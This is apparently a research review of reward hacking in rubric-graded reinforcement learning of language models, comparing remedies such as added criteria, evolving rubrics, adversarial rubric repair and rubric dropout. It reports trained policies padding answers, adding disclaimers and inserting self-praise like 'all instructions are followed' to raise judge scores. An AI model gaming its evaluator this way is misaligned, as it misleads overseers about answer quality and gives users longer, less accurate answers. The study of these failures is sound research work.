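Here o is an answer that the policy wrote with the rubric, and ℓ is its average log-probability per token, given the question alone (ℓ_prompt) or the question and the rubric (ℓ_rubric). The team averaged over ten answers to each of 300 questions. Apart from sampling error, Δ is never above zero. For example, an answer with an ℓ_rubric of −0.9 and an ℓ_prompt of −1.3 has a Δ of −0.4. If training raises ℓ_prompt to −1.0 and leaves ℓ_rubric unchanged, Δ rises to −0.1. Without the rubric, the policy is then more likely than before to write the kind of answer it writes when given the rubric.

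This is informative because the policy already writes good answers when it has the rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it, while the policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.38 at its best. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so a rising Δ meant that answers written without the rubric were becoming more like the good ones.

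Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Both rise early in training, which makes a high correlation fairly easy to get, so the timing of the peak is a harder test. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end. Across the three policy sizes in the weak medical setting, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the training reward.

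Those savings are small, and each setting had only one training run. A developer can recognise a peak only after the value has fallen for a while, so they need to keep earlier checkpoints. The method would fail for a policy that can't follow a rubric well, because Δ would measure the policy's closeness to poor answers. Since the rubric defines the target, Δ can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't mention, and an accurate judge would miss them too.

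Yang and colleagues try to slow the decline instead. Their rubric dropout method ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A policy that relies on a trick for satisfying one criterion gets no reward from it whenever that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well. The judge checks the full rubric anyway, so dropout requires no extra judging.

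These are the 8-billion-parameter policy's scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Criteria used at each step | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. In both subjects, the ordinary policy's peak score was higher than the dropout policy's late average, by 10 points in science. A developer who can find the peak therefore gains more from stopping there than from using dropout. Dropout is most useful when the developer might stop too late.

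## How training exploits what a rubric leaves out

An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be poor, even if the judge makes no mistakes, because a rubric never lists everything readers care about. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in their medical run with the strong judge, where judge errors were fairly rare. The reference panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions, both with and without the rubrics.

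With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities (the changes come from unrounded averages):

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
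| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three members of the panel gave the trained model higher ratings for completeness and lower ones for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

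The same medical policy showed a weaker version of this pattern on HealthBench questions. Its score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but judges given no rubric rated its answers 0.24 points worse overall. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a rising HealthBench score is weaker evidence of better answers than it appears.

### Criteria for presence and for absence

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, such as false or forbidden statements, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways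 it can go wrong.

Here is an invented rubric with about the same balance, for the question of how to cross the river while the Mill Street bridge is closed:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Mentions the shuttle bus | 6 |
| Gives March as the reopening date | 5 |
| Mentions that the closure is for repairs | 4 |
| Advises checking the council's website | 3 |
| Contains no false statements | 2 |

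"Take the free shuttle bus" answers the question and gets 8 of the 20 points, for a reward of 0.40. A full page that covers the first four points, gives the history of the bridge and contains five false statements gets 18 points, for a reward of 0.90. The judge applied the rubric correctly in both cases.

Adding text can raise the expected score even when the additions are unreliable. Suppose each new sentence has a 20% chance of meeting another 3-point criterion and a 25% chance of being false. In an answer with no errors so far, the sentence adds 0.20 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.1 points on average. In an answer that already contains a false statement, it adds 0.6, because the 2-point penalty for false statements applies only once.

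The policy's behaviour fits this account. These are the shares of the available weight that its answers earned before and after training:

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All criteria for presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
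| All criteria for absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Disclaimers rose the most, and a policy can add the same one to almost any medical answer. But the rubric-free judges did not rate the answers as any safer.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the answers to each question through eight stages of training. The score on criteria for presence had a correlation of 0.53 with length, 0.44 with the number of factual claims and 0.20 with the number of false ones. It had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. The answers may therefore contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

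These correlations do not prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Length and rubric scores both rose during training, so anything else that rose at the same time would correlate with them too. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a direct test, which is to train a second policy with more weight on faults and compare the two, but they did not run it. They also did only one training run for each setting.

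### Is a judge without a rubric a better standard?

The rubric-free judges still received a prompt with definitions of five qualities, including conciseness, and an instruction to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness rating also depended on the number of errors, with one or two giving a 5 and five or more giving a 1. A long answer could therefore score worse than a short one even if the same share of its claims were true. The prompt comes close to describing the fault the researchers expected to find, so the size of the preference for the untrained model may depend on how the prompt was worded.

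A judge without a rubric may also overlook an omission. A short answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction can look complete to anyone who doesn't know that the interaction matters and has no rubric that lists it.

However, an experiment whose judges had no such prompt supports the same conclusion. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics written by people. Its win rate against another model on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. But the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often it would win if both answers were equally long, went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so nearly all the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers.

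Rubric-free ratings are therefore useful for finding faults that a rubric omits, but they can't establish which answers are better. The most direct test would be to have doctors or patients compare the answers, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not do.

### Fixed criteria against padding

The simplest remedy is to add the missing criteria to the rubric. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the policy misled the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The team then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no odd additions such as verbose self-evaluation and that it end with a complete sentence.

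He and colleagues report that this solved the problem, and that without the two criteria the policy wrote overlong answers or praised itself. They give examples but no figures for the effect. With the full method, which also included a judge fine-tuned on human ratings, the answer met every criterion in 58.1% of test conversations, up from 51.4%. The score on IFEval, which uses programs to score answers, barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%), but the starting model had little room to improve.

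The reward rule probably made the two criteria more effective. An answer got 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so self-praise reduced the reward to 0. If the reward had been the share of criteria met, self-praise would have lowered it by only 0.1 on a rubric with ten criteria. Training with that fractional reward led to a score of 53.6%, compared with 58.1% for the all-or-nothing rule. The test also used an all-or-nothing rule, which may explain part of the difference. But the fractional reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%).

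An all-or-nothing reward would be a poor fit for the medical rubrics, which average 26 criteria. A policy that independently meets each criterion 90% of the time gets full marks on 35% of answers when the rubric has ten criteria, but only 6% when it has 26. The trained medical policy earned less than half of the available weight, so nearly every answer would get 0 and GRPO would have almost nothing to learn from.

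### New criteria during training

A fixed list can cover only faults that someone has thought of. Rezaei and colleagues instead look for missing criteria in the policy's own answers. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer still gets full marks if it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid, and it earns nothing extra for the useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

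At each training step, the method samples eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. The language model o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. About eight criteria remain after duplicates are removed, and the method adds them to the human-written rubric before calculating the reward.

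Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. Let g_U be the direction in which training would push the policy if the rubric contained every criterion that matters, and g_R the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ G × W

Here W is the total weight of the missing criteria, and G measures how sensitive the log-probabilities of the policy's answers are to its parameters. The result holds because each missing criterion is either met or not, so the two rewards for an answer can differ by at most W. Adding criteria that carry half of the missing weight would halve the limit, but not necessarily the error, which may be far below the limit. A badly chosen criterion would also introduce a new error.

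The table compares ways of adding criteria. The win rates come from the policies trained on general questions, and the GPQA scores from those trained on science and mathematics. The fixed criteria are the general ones that Viswanathan and colleagues added to their checklists.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
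| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With fixed criteria added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from pairs, starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With criteria from pairs, previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Comparing pairs gave the best results in every column. But the length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.4 to 3.5 points over human-written rubrics, while the ordinary win rate rose by about 8, so much of the gain was still associated with longer answers. On the length-controlled measure, the fixed criteria did almost as well as the pairs from the previous step and used far fewer resources. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it amounts to only about four of the benchmark's 198 questions.

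### Criteria based on search results

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, applied a similar idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. A language model often can't write a good rubric for such answers from memory. Their method therefore searches the web before training and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes the initial criteria.

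At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to the same question and the policy's search results. It then writes positive criteria for useful information the rubric doesn't yet cover and negative criteria for undesirable behaviour. For example, the policy could raise its citation score by copying passages word for word, and a negative criterion can penalise this copying.

The number of criteria would soon become unmanageable, so the program keeps only those that best separate the current answers. If all eight answers meet a criterion, its scores have a standard deviation of 0, and the program removes it. A criterion that four of the eight meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it ranks above one that only a single answer meets, which has a standard deviation of 0.33. The initial criteria stay throughout training, regardless of how they rank.

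This rule has a possible drawback for penalties. Once a fault disappears from the policy's answers, they all get the same score on the criterion that penalizes it, and the program drops that criterion. If the fault comes back, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

Without the evolving criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. In a separate comparison after 500 steps, rubrics based on the initial searches led to an average score of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from memory and 54.7 before reinforcement learning. With the rubrics written from memory, the HealthBench score fell from 37.5 to 34.8.

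The method did not depend on a stronger model to supervise the policy. The policy averaged 53.9 before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, it averaged 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, wrote the evolving criteria and judged the answers, and 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini filled those roles.

People wrote or checked the rubrics in all four benchmarks, so these rubrics provide a test separate from the training rubrics, but they could reward added content in the same way. Shao and colleagues also tested the policy on short questions with known answers, although its reinforcement learning had used only long ones. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. This is good evidence that the training as a whole improved the policy's research, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the evolving rubrics. The team also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark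 scores.

### Telling the best answers apart

A rubric can also fail by giving good and excellent answers the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* why mistakes at the top of the scale matter most. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy for a reward r multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Answers with high rewards therefore end up with most of the probability.

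Suppose the starting model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. If the reward equals the true quality, the best tenth of the answers ends up with 63% of the probability and the worst half with less than 1%, and the average quality is 0.90. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half leaves the average at about 0.90, while reversing its ranking of the better half lowers the average to 0.60.

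To make rubrics better at separating the best answers, Zhang and colleagues collected answers to each question from strong language models. A program scored them with the current rubric and selected the top two. GPT-4.1 then identified how those two differed and used the difference to revise the rubric, and the process repeated. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

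They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The PRBench scores are for the benchmark's finance questions, which have expert-written rubrics. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's medical answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric | HealthBench | PRBench (finance) | GPT-4.1 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.172 | 0.174 | 10.8% |
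| Written from the question alone | 0.300 | 0.269 | 21.7% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 0.291 | 0.269 | 22.4% |
| Refined on one pair from a strong model | 0.316 | 0.284 | 26.5% |
| Refined on four pairs from a strong model | 0.335 | 0.296 | 31.4% |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 0.351 | 0.302 | 34.4% |

In longer runs, scores with the unrefined rubrics soon peaked and fell, while scores with the most refined ones held up until late in training. The GPT-4.1 preferences are weak evidence because GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so HealthBench and PRBench are better checks. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both roles so that differences in preference between the rubric writer and the final judge would not confuse the comparison.

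Even the refined rubrics were poor at ranking good answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, up from 40.3% before refinement, with ties counted as errors.

Refinement may also do little about padding. The most common change, 16.7% of the total, was to require explicit statements or justifications, which rewards adding text. Only 6.6% of the changes added penalties or prohibitions. These came more often from pairs of weaker answers, probably because two excellent answers are unlikely to have many faults.

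### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rubric Armor*, looks for faults in a rubric more directly. Before training begins, one language model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. For example, if the question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only the capital's name, the model could get full marks by answering that the capital is Paris, a city in Asia.

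The attack counts only if a judge confirms that the answer meets every criterion and a separate quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other criteria are still sound. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. The rubrics hardly got longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the benefit came from better criteria rather than more of them.

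Both parts of the attack were necessary. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defects.

In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered three policies and five measures. The length-controlled AlpacaEval results are the most relevant to padding:

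| Policy | No training | Rubric written in one step | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics had a slightly higher raw win rate (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor was ahead after adjusting for length. The final judge, GPT-4.1, is closely related to GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used to help build the rubrics, so the two could share some preferences.

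Seven rounds of attack are also far fewer than the attempts a policy makes in training. A criterion stating that Paris is in Europe catches one false statement, but the policy can still make others.

### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues, whose rubric dropout method ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, leave the criteria themselves unchanged. They explain the effect with a calculation. Take an answer's lead over the average of its group and split it by criterion, so that criterion k contributes a_k points. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the lead has

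mean = (1 − f) × Σ a_k and variance = f(1 − f) × Σ a_k²

Suppose two answers each lead by 6 points, one with all 6 points on a single criterion and the other with 1 point on each of six criteria. Under dropout with f = 0.5, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion, which should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only that criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

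Dropping criteria at random protects less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward stating the typical age range for a childhood injury, independent dropout at 50% removes both only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so it removes both 50% of the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues highlight.

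These differences may be partly chance. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical policy had repeated runs. One run with ordinary dropout scored 26.2%, 3 points better than training without dropout, but another scored 23.1%, no better than without it. The two runs with block dropout scored 25.1% and 25.9%. The larger gains in science are less likely to be noise.

For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria helped, but dropping 60% lowered the score slightly. Giving more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differed also lowered the score, from 28.2% to 27.0%. *DR Tulu*'s rule of keeping the criteria with the most varied scores may therefore have a similar effect, although that method also continually adds new criteria.

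Dropout is better suited to handling a judge's errors than gaps in a rubric. If no criterion mentions padding, hiding half of the criteria can't introduce a penalty for it. Dropout also preserves, on average, the balance between criteria that reward including things and criteria that reward leaving them out, so padding that meets more criteria still raises the reward.

### How independent the tests were

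To show that a remedy works, a test should compare training with and without it, using an evaluator that had no part in the reward. These are the closest tests for each remedy:

| Remedy | Test | Does the test use rubrics? | Result without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed criteria against padding | Examples only | – | No figures |
| New criteria from pairs of answers | GPQA answer key | No | 36.2% and 38.1% |
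| Evolving criteria based on searches | Three benchmarks | Mostly | Up to 2 points higher |
| Refinement on the best answers | HealthBench | Yes | 0.300 and 0.351 |
| Attack and repair | Length-controlled AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B | No | 30.2% and 33.6% |
| Dropout, 8-billion-parameter policy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on science questions | Yes | 50.4% and 57.4% |

The answer key is the most independent test, but multiple-choice questions can't reveal padding. The tests with the largest gains use new rubrics, which can detect a trick that worked only on the training rubric or its judge. They are less useful for detecting a general habit of adding content, because that habit can also raise scores on new rubrics, as it probably did on HealthBench in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Length-controlled comparisons are the best of these tests for detecting that habit, and they showed modest gains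 of about 2 to 4 points for 7-billion-parameter policies.
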